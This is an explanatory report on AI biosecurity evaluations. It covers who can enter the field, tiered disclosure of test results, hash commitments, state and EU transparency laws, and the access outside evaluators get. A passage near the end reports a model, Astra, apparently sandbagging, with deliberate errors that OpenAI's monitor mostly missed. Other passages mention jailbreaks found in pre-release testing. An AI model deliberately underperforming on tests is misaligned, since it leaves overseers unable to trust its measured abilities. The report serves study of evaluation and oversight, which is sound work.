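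Even people who get a job in the field may not get the information they need to do it. People who screen orders for synthetic DNA have to judge whether a customer could use a sequence as a weapon, but one expert told 80,000 Hours that the government gives them only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. The expert complained that these screeners are treated as "untrusted third parties".

### Other obstacles may matter more

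Gregory Lewis, lead author of the 2018 paper on information hazards in biotechnology, replied to Crawford and colleagues that hazardous information is often, "perhaps usually", not the main reason for discretion in biosecurity. Lewis described biosecurity as a mature field with many powerful interests, where even a harmless policy proposal can be politically delicate. With three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, Lewis had roughly average credentials at most expert meetings and well below average experience. Lewis advised newcomers to build up knowledge, contacts and credibility.

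The post's amateur co-author answered that several conversations about disease had ended early or turned into long discussions of information hazards, even when the co-author was being careful. Many of the people raising the concern seemed to understand that concept better than they understood biology. Both accounts can be true, because Lewis was describing meetings of experts and the co-author was describing the informal gatherings where outsiders start.

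Lewis's explanation fits AI testing less well, since nobody has decades of experience in it, but employers still want credentials. An advert for a *Biological Safety Research Scientist* at Anthropic lists a doctorate in a biological subject first among the requirements. RAND's *AI Biosecurity Evaluations Research Scientist* job requires a doctorate even at the lowest grade, although RAND accepts subjects from computer science to virology. The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship takes people who have a graduate degree, are working towards a doctorate, or have three years' professional experience. Even if developers published every threat model, the RAND job would still require a doctorate.

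People can also learn most of the necessary skills on harmless material. The role in SecureBio's *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* involves running the organisation's tests with Inspect, a free, open-source framework. A beginner can use Inspect to test models on baking or car repair, and will face the same problems with scoring, refusals and wasted attempts. Active Site, a nonprofit that runs uplift studies, wants a research associate who can grow cells, copy DNA and measure the results. People learn much of this in ordinary biology laboratories.

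People who train on harmless substitutes don't learn to recognise which step really holds attackers back. This matters most for the few who design and interpret tests, and much less for those who write the software, run the laboratory or analyse the data.

### Jobs and training places

The available figures suggest a growing field with few openings for beginners. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 287 biosecurity roles in 2025. Only 44 (15%) were tagged as suitable for entry-level applicants, but 144 (half) were open to people with less than five years' experience. These roles cover all of biosecurity, and the tags show only who could apply. Where competition is strong, a junior post may go to someone much more experienced.

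Testing AI models for biological risk has grown quickly from a small base. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. Even after that growth, one nonprofit's team has room for only a few of the people who might want to join.

Training programmes are small too. A London post advertised in spring 2026, *Biosecurity Research Manager*, would involve guiding 8 to 12 fellows. According to *About the Fellowship*, ERA invites only about the top 20% of applicants to a first interview for its winter 2027 fellowship, which is not specifically about biology. None of these programmes seems to have published how many people apply, so outsiders cannot calculate an acceptance rate.

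If the number of places is fixed, secrecy may affect who enters the field even if it hardly changes how many people do. If 200 people apply for ten places, ten will get in whether or not threat models are public. But when the useful knowledge passes through private conversations, those ten are more likely to have already known someone in the field. More funding would add places, but even without it, more openness would make the competition fairer.

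### The case for a small, vetted field

Some specialists don't want entry to be much easier. One expert told 80,000 Hours that biosecurity needs more experts but should never become a "populous movement", because public discussion might inspire attackers. The expert compared the situation to the early 1940s, when even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret.

Bakerlee and Alexanian worry that well-meaning discussion groups could become the main source of new ideas for catastrophic attacks, since many biosecurity professionals concentrate on smaller threats. They illustrate the harm with a hypothetical weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If no group discusses the design, it will become widely known in ten years, leaving 20 years of exposure. If a discussion group makes it widely known today, the exposure lasts all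 30 years, and that part of the risk grows by half.

They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a catastrophe. Under their own assumptions, though, the risk would rise by 2.5% of its original level, so a 10% risk would become 10.25%. That increase is still a terrible result for one conversation, but in this example it is a tenth of what their wording suggests.

Secrets also become harder to keep as more people know them. If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, it has about a 10% chance of getting out when ten people know it and a 63% chance when a hundred do. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk rises with the number of people for any realistic figure.

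This is a good argument for letting few people know any particular secret, but a much weaker one for keeping the field small, because most people in the field don't need to know the secret. For example, a statistician can calculate a test's margin of error without seeing the attack scenario.

Dividing up knowledge in this way has a drawback. Crawford and colleagues warn that people who see only their own part of a project may not notice that the whole is harmful. People working on a capability test may also fail to notice that the test is useless. For example, the statistician could produce an excellent confidence interval for a set of questions that have nothing to do with the real obstacle.

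Members of a small group may also share blind spots. The expert who had struggled to define the problem blamed a "faulty assumption" that a few people from very similar backgrounds could solve it in a room together. Clearance rules, which select for nationality and long residence, make a group more likely to be this similar, as do personal networks. The best compromise is probably a large field in which only a small, deliberately varied group sees the most dangerous material.

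### Remedies

The easiest remedy is written guidance, and some already exists. Bakerlee and Alexanian's list of safe topics gives nervous beginners specific things to talk about. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects meant to benefit the long-term future, has summarised the main writing on information hazards. It estimates that reading its summaries and the most important posts takes one to four hours.

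But guidance for a discussion group is little help to someone deciding whether to publish a new test. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller procedure, but it gives roles to a lead researcher, the organisation's leadership and an independent reviewer, so a student working alone can't easily use it. Written guidance can also make readers too cautious. Nonlinear quotes a survey of effective altruists in which a few people said that certain groups were far more cautious than experts thought necessary.

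An advice line helps people who have read the guidance and still aren't sure. Bakerlee and Alexanian provide contact forms, allow anonymous questions, and ask people not to include details of a possible hazard in the first message. Anonymity matters because a beginner may not want to put a naive question to someone who might later decide on their funding. The authors note that Alexanian, one of the three contacts, isn't a grantmaker in the field. But a service that depends on three busy people could not handle many questions.

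A gated forum would let newcomers discuss moderately sensitive material, such as test questions with the pathogen's name removed, and get criticism from several experts at once. But someone has to decide who gets in. Nonlinear's summary includes a warning that a secret network for discussing risks will exclude some people and may have bad social effects. If members get in through personal recommendations, the forum will still exclude newcomers who lack connections. Checking applicants' identities and asking for a sample of their work would be fairer. The most dangerous material should stay off the forum anyway, since one careless member could expose it.

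Mentored training helps newcomers most, because it can provide material, criticism and a reference from someone employers trust. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme on AI and biosecurity that is open to any adult and requires no degree. ERA's partner, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, recruited for a summer 2026 round and hoped to attract doctoral students and professionals from neighbouring fields, as well as early-career researchers. A mentor can also judge how much each person is ready to see, which no written list can do. The main limit is that one mentor can supervise only a few people.

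None of these remedies gets anyone a security clearance. Only employers and governments can address that barrier, by sponsoring new recruits, as Britain's institute does, and by requiring clearance only for jobs that involve classified material.

### How to measure the effect

There is strong evidence that some jobs are closed to people without the right citizenship or clearance, because the employers say so. There is reasonable evidence that secrecy frustrates people already in biosecurity, although it comes from a small and overlapping group. There is almost no evidence about people who gave up on entering the field, who matter most for this question. Comparing biology with cybersecurity can't fill this gap, because work in biology also requires laboratories and doctorates, which could keep people out regardless of secrecy.

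A randomised trial could separate the effect of information from the effect of contacts. Researchers would recruit 126 people with a suitable background in biology or machine learning, screen them, and give them all the same eight-week course based on public material. A random half would also get restricted practice material, such as real test questions and partly redacted threat models. Separately, a random half would get an experienced mentor. This would create four groups of about 32 people, who would get the restricted material, a mentor, both, or neither.

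At the end, all participants would design a test on a harmless subject and criticise a flawed one. Experts would mark the work without knowing who had received what. Each comparison would involve 63 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. If only the restricted material improved the work, and not the mentor, secrecy would look like a serious obstacle to learning. The opposite result would suggest that newcomers mainly lack guidance.

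Testing the effect on hiring would take more people. The researchers would need about 138 people in each group, or 276 in all, to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share who find a job in the field within a year. At ten fellows a round, a single programme would need 28 rounds, so several programmes would have to pool their applicants.

Even then, the trial would miss people who never apply. Researchers could survey final-year biology and computing students, and contact them again two years later, to learn how many had considered this work and what put them off. A quicker and cheaper first step would be for fellowships to publish their applicant numbers and ask everyone who withdraws or is turned down what they did next.

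## Deciding what to publish, share privately or withhold

Someone has to decide what to redact from a threat model before it can be shown to newcomers. For biology, AI companies have a shared proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published it on 18 March 2025 after discussions with experts. Under this approach, called tiered disclosure, the public gets some of the information about a test, trusted parties get more, and the rest stays with the few people who need it.

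### The three tiers

Tier 1 covers information for the public. The Forum recommends that developers publish the question a test was meant to answer, the general field of biology, the kind of test, the participants' expertise, the models tested, the method of analysis, the main findings and the limitations. They should also publish the scores of any human participants and one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus blacked out. If they used a public benchmark, they should report its methods and results in full.

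Member companies did not follow all of this advice. The three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out within about three months of the Forum's proposal but lacked sample questions.

Tier 2 is for what the Forum calls trusted networks, and covers full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and elicitation. The trusted parties are government agencies, "trusted members of the research community", other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. A rival company qualifies by developing AI, but a university virologist must first be accepted as trusted, and the Forum doesn't explain how that happens or who decides. Even trusted parties may not see everything, because the Forum wants full threat models for the most serious threats to stay mostly private.

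Tier 3 covers specific weaknesses in a model, such as a method that gets it to produce hazardous information, along with private test sets and the data used to make a model better at biology. The Forum would withhold this material even from trusted networks and share it only with those who need it to make a decision, such as the developer, an evaluator or a national security agency.

The tiers protect business interests as well as public safety. The Forum puts some test methods in Tier 2 because they are proprietary, and cites commercial concerns as one reason for keeping training data in Tier 3.

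The Forum seems too strict in recommending that the detailed methods of uplift studies be shared only within trusted networks, or not at all. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus, and its public design made it more useful. Whether a study's methods are hazardous depends on what the participants were making.

The experts disagreed most clearly about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their methods, because readers need them to interpret a score and other testers need them to reproduce it. The Forum found too little agreement to put elicitation in Tier 1, since the same methods could help someone misuse a model. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the number of hours spent and general principles, such as whether the model had tools. These details tell readers how hard the testers tried, which is what they most need to know when a model gets a low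 score. They aren't enough to repeat the test, and they fall short of what STREAM requires for full credit.

### Sorting a test about pumpkins

Suppose a company decided that giant pumpkins were a menace, and wanted to know whether its model could help a beginner grow one. It gives 40 people who have never gardened a plot each, and lets half of them use the model. It also writes 50 questions about ailing pumpkin plants. The model answers 31 correctly, or 62%, while experienced growers average 45%. The company might sort the information like this:

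| Item | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The question: does the model help beginners grow a 500 kg pumpkin? | 1 | It gives no method |
| The design: a controlled trial and a 50-question test | 1 | Readers need it to judge the evidence |
| The participants: 40 adults with no gardening experience | 1 | It shows whom the result applies to |
| The model's name | 1 | This could change if the model turned out to be easy to misuse |
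| A sample question about yellowing leaves, with the seed variety blacked out | 1 | It shows the kind of skill tested |
| The scores, and the growers' average | 1 | The model's score means little without a comparison |
| The limitations: few participants and one growing season | 1 | It guards against reading too much into the result |
| The hours spent on elicitation | 1 | It shows effort without giving a recipe |
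| The prompts and tools that worked best | 2 | Other testers could use them, and so could a rogue gardener |
| The threat model: the variety, the feeding schedule and the week when most beginners fail | 2 | It is close to a growing guide |
| The other 49 questions and answers | 3 | They are a private test set |
| The wording that makes the model ignore its ban on pumpkin advice | 3 | Anyone could use it at once |

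A reader of the public items can calculate that the model's score has a margin of error of about 13 points and see that the questions call for diagnosis, which is harder than recalling facts. But they can't tell whether yellow leaves are related to the week when most beginners fail, because that week is in Tier 2.

### When the result determines the tier

The Forum lets the tier depend on the result for eight of the 18 items on its list, including the model's name, the task examples and the main findings. For example, developers should normally name the models they tested, but not if the results reveal a weakness in one of them that could greatly increase the risk.

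The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous. Describing the test reveals less if the model lacks the ability. The claim is also a reason to treat the model as safe, so outsiders should be able to check it. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

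This is sensible for scores, analysis and limitations. It works less well for threat models, because an attacker could still use a plan that today's model can't help with. Elicitation methods that failed on one model might also succeed on the next.

A larger difficulty is that readers can learn from what a developer leaves out. Suppose that 20 of every 100 tests find a dangerous ability, and that developers publish full reports on 90% of the reassuring results but only 10% of the alarming ones. If they publish thin reports on the rest, eight of those will cover reassuring results and 18 will cover alarming ones. A reader who sees a thin report and knows the developers' habits can put the chance of an alarming result at 18 in 26, or 69%, without learning the details. After a full report, the chance is below 3%.

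An attacker can make the same inference. This does little harm if the company announces the level of risk anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra. But smaller omissions can reveal more. The Forum suggests that, depending on the results, a developer may want to keep the specific branch of biology private. If a company usually reports separate scores for viruses, bacteria and toxins, then leaves out toxins, an attacker can infer that the toxin results were the worrying ones.

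A developer can avoid this by deciding before the test which items it will publish, and keeping to that list whatever the results. But it must then withhold some harmless details after reassuring results, or publish some awkward ones after alarming results. A fixed list is probably best for anything that identifies a particular route to harm. Developers can be more flexible about the rest.

The developer also decides which results to publish, share privately or withhold. It judges whether its model has crossed the threshold, and that judgement determines how much evidence it has to show. A company with an embarrassing result can publish less and describe this as caution. Many recent results, such as those for Claude Opus 4, don't fall clearly on either side of the threshold, and the Forum doesn't specify how open a developer should be about them. Outside evaluators could check the developer's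 decisions, but only if they see the unpublished results and are free to publish their disagreement.

### Canada's advice to evaluators

The Canadian AI Safety Institute says evaluators should be as open as possible and decide deliberately what to hold back. The Forum has the opposite default and would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. The Canadian advice, published by ISED, is for anyone who tests AI models, including developers, and covers every kind of test.

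At a minimum, the institute asks evaluators to explain the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, and the limits of the results. Unlike the Forum's list, it also wants them to disclose conflicts of interest, such as whether the developer paid for the test. It goes into more detail about scoring, too. If one AI model grades another's answers, the evaluator should give the grader's version and instructions, and state how far people checked its work.

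| | Frontier Model Forum | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Share more widely only with high confidence that it is safe | Be as open as possible, and withhold selectively |
| Trusted parties | Governments, trusted researchers, other AI developers, vendors and facilitators | Governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies |
| Most restricted material | Goes to those who need it for a decision | Goes to the developer or owner of the system, so that it can fix problems |
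| Private test questions | Publish one, redacted | Describe how the set was made and checked, possibly with made-up examples |

The Forum and the Canadian institute would nonetheless withhold similar material. The institute's list covers hazardous test questions, methods of getting past safeguards, and questions that later models might train on. In practice, the two differ mainly on doubtful cases, which the Forum would keep private by default and the institute would publish.

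Canada's trusted parties also seem better suited than rival developers to checking a company's claims. A rival understands the technology but may want the same things kept secret, while an independent oversight body has less reason to protect the industry.

Ordinary AI testing falls well short of even the Canadian minimum. Reuel and colleagues found that the median public benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Most of those benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons, so neglect probably explains much of the missing information.

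### Redacted questions and delayed release

Evaluators can redact part of a test question instead of publishing it in full or withholding it. The redacted question still shows readers what kind of skill it tests, but a specialist may be able to work out the missing word from the remaining details. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to analyse what someone could infer from whatever they share, which for a virology question means asking a virologist to try to fill in the missing word.

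A made-up question, similar in form but about a harmless subject, avoids that danger, but readers have to trust that the real questions are like it. They also have to trust that a redacted sample is typical, since a company can choose its most impressive question. Choosing the sample at random would help.

An evaluator can also publish part of a test and keep the rest private. The Canadian institute recommends this as a check on contamination, and thinks impartial outside bodies are well placed to hold the private part. If a model scores 80% on the published questions and 55% on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably seen the published ones in training. The institute warns that the private part has to be large, because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones and train their models on them.

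Delaying disclosure is useful when a danger is temporary, as with a flaw in a model's safeguards. The Forum would let a developer share a specific weakness more widely once it has fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months. A deadline keeps the secrecy from becoming permanent, but it can pass before the developer has fixed the problem.

Software security has well-established deadlines for disclosing flaws. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws its models find in other people's software, sets a usual limit of 90 days for those reported before 2027. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details with defenders after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days if it isn't, or as soon as a repair comes out. It generally waits 30 days after a repair before publishing full technical details,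 so that users have time to install the repair.

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw to a program's maintainers on 4 January 2027. If nobody fixes it, Anthropic is due to publish the details on 3 February. If a fix comes out on 14 January, Anthropic can share some details then, but would usually hold the full account until 13 February. It may allow two more weeks if the maintainers are making progress, and it aims to disclose within seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

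Deadlines only help if companies meet them. About three weeks after Anthropic opened its public ledger of flaws, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit undisclosed. Garrity also complained that the policy's exceptions and its separate waiting period after a repair made the real deadline hard to work out. The criticism is fair, but outsiders could make it only because Anthropic had published both the policy and the ledger.

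### How a hash commitment works

While a finding is still secret, its owner can prove that it already exists in writing. The method is called a hash commitment, after the short code computed from a file. The company in the pumpkin example could use one to fix its test result before announcing it:

1. It writes the finding in a file: "The model answered 31 of 50 questions correctly."
2. It adds a long random string of characters to the file.
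3. It calculates the file's hash and publishes only the hash, in a place where others can record the date.
4. It keeps the file secret and unchanged.
5. Later it publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can calculate the hash again and compare it with the one published earlier.

The random string stops people from guessing the secret. Without it, anyone who knew the wording could hash it with each of the 51 possible scores, from 0 to 50, and see which hash matched. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years.

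If the hashes match in step 5, the text existed when the company published the hash and hasn't changed since. The company can't have changed the score to 21, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash under a sound modern hashing method.

A match between the hash and the revealed file doesn't prove that the text is true. The company could have invented the score or run a useless test. A hash also doesn't oblige anyone to reveal the file. If a test has 51 possible scores, a dishonest company could publish a hash for each one and later reveal whichever suited it. Readers can guard against this by counting the hashes and asking what happened to the others.

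Commitments could also help with the thresholds that Reed and colleagues wanted companies to state in advance. A company that considers its thresholds sensitive could write them in a file before a test, publish a hash of the file, and reveal the thresholds with the results. Readers would then know that the company hadn't changed them after seeing the score. If the thresholds had to stay secret, an outside evaluator could check the file privately.

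### Anthropic's commitments in 2026

Anthropic published 15 hashes with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as commitments of this kind for unpatched flaws. They covered reports and working demonstrations of flaws in software including web browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They acknowledged that the method has limits, since the files "could be empty".

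The company later extended this to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of those flaws, about 12%, had been fixed.

Each entry at first shows only a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, the entry also shows the date of discovery and how serious the flaw seems. When the disclosure period ends, the project's name and the type of flaw appear, and readers can usually download the original text and check it against the hash. By November the company had published details of dozens of flaws, including some in LibreOffice and Wireshark.

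The list of what goes into each hashed file in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes a description of the flaw, its location in the code, and instructions for reproducing it, but no random string. The omission probably matters little here, because nobody could guess several paragraphs of technical description word for word. It would matter a great deal if Anthropic used the same format to commit to a single test score, which outsiders could find by hashing each possible score.

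The dates are weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes the date beside each hash from its own records and acknowledges that it can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An entry dated 1 May therefore doesn't prove that the file existed on 1 May. To prove that, someone outside the company needs a copy of the ledger saved around that time. Anthropic makes such copies more useful by publishing a hash of the data behind each dated version of the page.

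Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. This makes it hard to publish many guesses and quietly drop the bad ones. But the claim behind a genuine commitment can still be wrong, as has already happened with the ledger. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. The hashes did not help Anthropic spot the duplicates, because two differently worded descriptions of the same flaw have different hashes.

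### What the law requires

Tiers and hashes are voluntary, but the law now requires some publication. California enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

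California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and update it at least once a year if necessary. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which it can do in a system card. The law doesn't specifically require sample questions, margins of error or human baselines, so a report could comply and still do badly on STREAM.

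Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. This could help readers tell whether a redaction conceals a trade secret or a biological hazard. But the duty applies only to redactions, so a developer that leaves an awkward detail out of its summary from the start apparently doesn't have to explain the omission.

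The section doesn't require developers to send the unredacted version to anyone. An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have given the attorney general access to the full safety protocol, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff who need them may see them.

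New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version borrows California's language on safety frameworks and model reports, and allows redactions on the same grounds. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries of internal risks, and may share them with other agencies. The office can also write new rules on what developers must publish, so New York's requirements could become stricter than California's.

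Both laws face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in December 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself.

The European Union gives its regulator much more information and the public less. Companies can voluntarily use its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and model reports, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce a serious risk, and can leave out sensitive details. The Act's duties for general-purpose models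 have applied since August 2025, and under its original timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Act in force; Code voluntary |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same | Summaries, where necessary |
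| What officials get in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full framework and model reports |

The European arrangement makes redactions easier to check, because an official can read the redacted text, but California's is better for outside researchers, who get a document with every major release and an explanation of what is missing. A state could combine the two by requiring developers to send it the full version. At the least, it could require them to publish a hash of the full version alongside the redacted one, so that an investigator who obtained the full version years later could confirm that nobody had changed it.

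For now, California's officials may be most likely to learn from a company's employees what it has blacked out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who take information to the attorney general or a federal authority. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

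## What access outside evaluators get

A developer can let outside evaluators see some of what it blacks out. California's law makes a large developer report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require it to involve any. Evaluators therefore have to negotiate for access, and the terms they get limit what their results can show.

### Structured access

In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, proposed structured access as a middle option between releasing a model for anyone to download and keeping it entirely private. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through an interface that allows some uses and prevents others. Researchers later applied the idea to testing, because a developer can use an interface to give vetted evaluators much more access than customers get, without handing over the model itself.

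In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three things a developer could offer outside evaluators: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They wrote the paper partly because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means.

### What a test of the public model measures

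Anyone can test the public version of a model, but its safeguards interfere with testing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work might also be rerouted.

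Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology because its tests showed the model could significantly help an attacker, and because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The block let people in other fields use the model weeks or months sooner.

An outsider who ran a biology test on Fable 5 would mostly have been testing Opus 4.8, as Anthropic acknowledged in its system card. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and scores about as well unless its safeguards trigger, in which case it scores about as well as Opus 4.8.

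*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows how much the handling of refusals can change a model's score. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as wrong. These scores placed it second and 94th, respectively.

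Neither figure measures what Fable can do. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable might have got all the refused questions right or none of them, so its own score could be anywhere from about 56% to 100%. A public tester learns even less from biology and cybersecurity questions, because Fable refused nearly all of them, according to Vals AI.

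Tests of autonomy have the same problem. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists some AI-development work among the blocked subjects, such as building systems for training a model across many machines. The safeguards also check everything the model reads, so a file it opens halfway through a long task can trigger a switch to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

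A model's scores can also change when only its safeguards have changed. When Fable 5 returned after Anthropic temporarily withdrew it, it scored 54.8% on a software-engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. *Fable 5 is back*, by the test's maker, Mercor, attributes the drop mainly to a new cybersecurity filter. In August Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, which cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in its own testing. By then, the biology requests that were still switched went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. Biology scores from July and September could therefore differ greatly even if Fable itself had not changed.

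Some evaluators need to keep their own test questions secret. Anthropic keeps everything users send to Fable 5 for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its official tests on the model under that rule because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

Tests of the public model can still show what an ordinary user can get from it, but not what it could do for someone who stole it or got around the safeguards, which is what a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to establish.

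### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Requests and answers, the model's written reasoning, and versions without refusals or filters | Further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probability the model gives each word | The model's internal calculations, which the evaluator can read and alter |
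| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools, sensitive topics in its training data, its safeguards, and brief statements about the company's own tests | How the company ran its own tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| What an evaluator can conclude | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do, and how well the safeguards resist attack | The most accurate estimate available, and whether the company's reported results hold up |
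| When it might be suitable | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | When the decision to release depends on the result |

AL1 solves the problem with Fable by letting the evaluator turn off the filters and use a version that doesn't refuse. The model's written reasoning also helps show whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. But the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a low score may still mean they didn't find the right one.

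Further training, which becomes possible at AL2, can reveal abilities that prompting misses. Seeing the model's probabilities makes some measurements much quicker. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 60% of the time. An evaluator would need to ask about 370 times to estimate that figure to within five percentage points (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 369). An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 60% from a single request. This works only when the model answers directly, because a model that reasons first may reason differently each time.

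Evaluators would need AL3 access to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate errors when it had access only to the model's written reasoning. The model's internal calculations may contain signs that the written reasoning doesn't, though most of the evidence for this comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried to detect sandbagging this way in a company's private model.

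Information from the company helps an evaluator interpret a result. A company might share as little as a yes or no answer to a question. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full transcripts, an evaluator could check whether the company's tests were any good, including whether it had reported only scores obtained with the safeguards on.

Deep access and detailed information don't help an evaluator much without enough time to use them. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

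Real arrangements don't match these levels exactly. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1, it received more information than AL1 requires, including an interview with an employee, but it had only ten business days with the model, half the AL1 minimum. A developer that advertised "AL2 access" could similarly give more than AL2 requires in one respect and less in another, so reporting all three separately would be more informative.

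Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They based the levels on what companies had disclosed about past access. How the levels match the Code's wording is their own interpretation, and the EU's AI Office might read the Code differently.

### Testing time and final versions

Conditions in 2026 often fell short of AL1. Some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, and the number of requests was capped.

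A cap on requests per minute can use up most of a short testing period. Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks, wants five attempts at each, and needs 100 requests per attempt, for a total of 100,000 requests. If the connection accepts 60 requests a minute and four testers share it equally, the evaluator gets 15 a minute, and the test takes more than four and a half days around the clock. An evaluator who has a week and discovers on the fifth day that a tool was set up wrongly has no time to start again.

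Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed such conditions on the fact that testing is voluntary. Companies don't have to give anyone access, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who complains loudly about a short testing period may not get access again.

Good tests are also becoming more expensive. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders.

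Even a well-funded evaluator may not get to test the final product. In April 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. It also said outside testers in its own programme had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not check the final version itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

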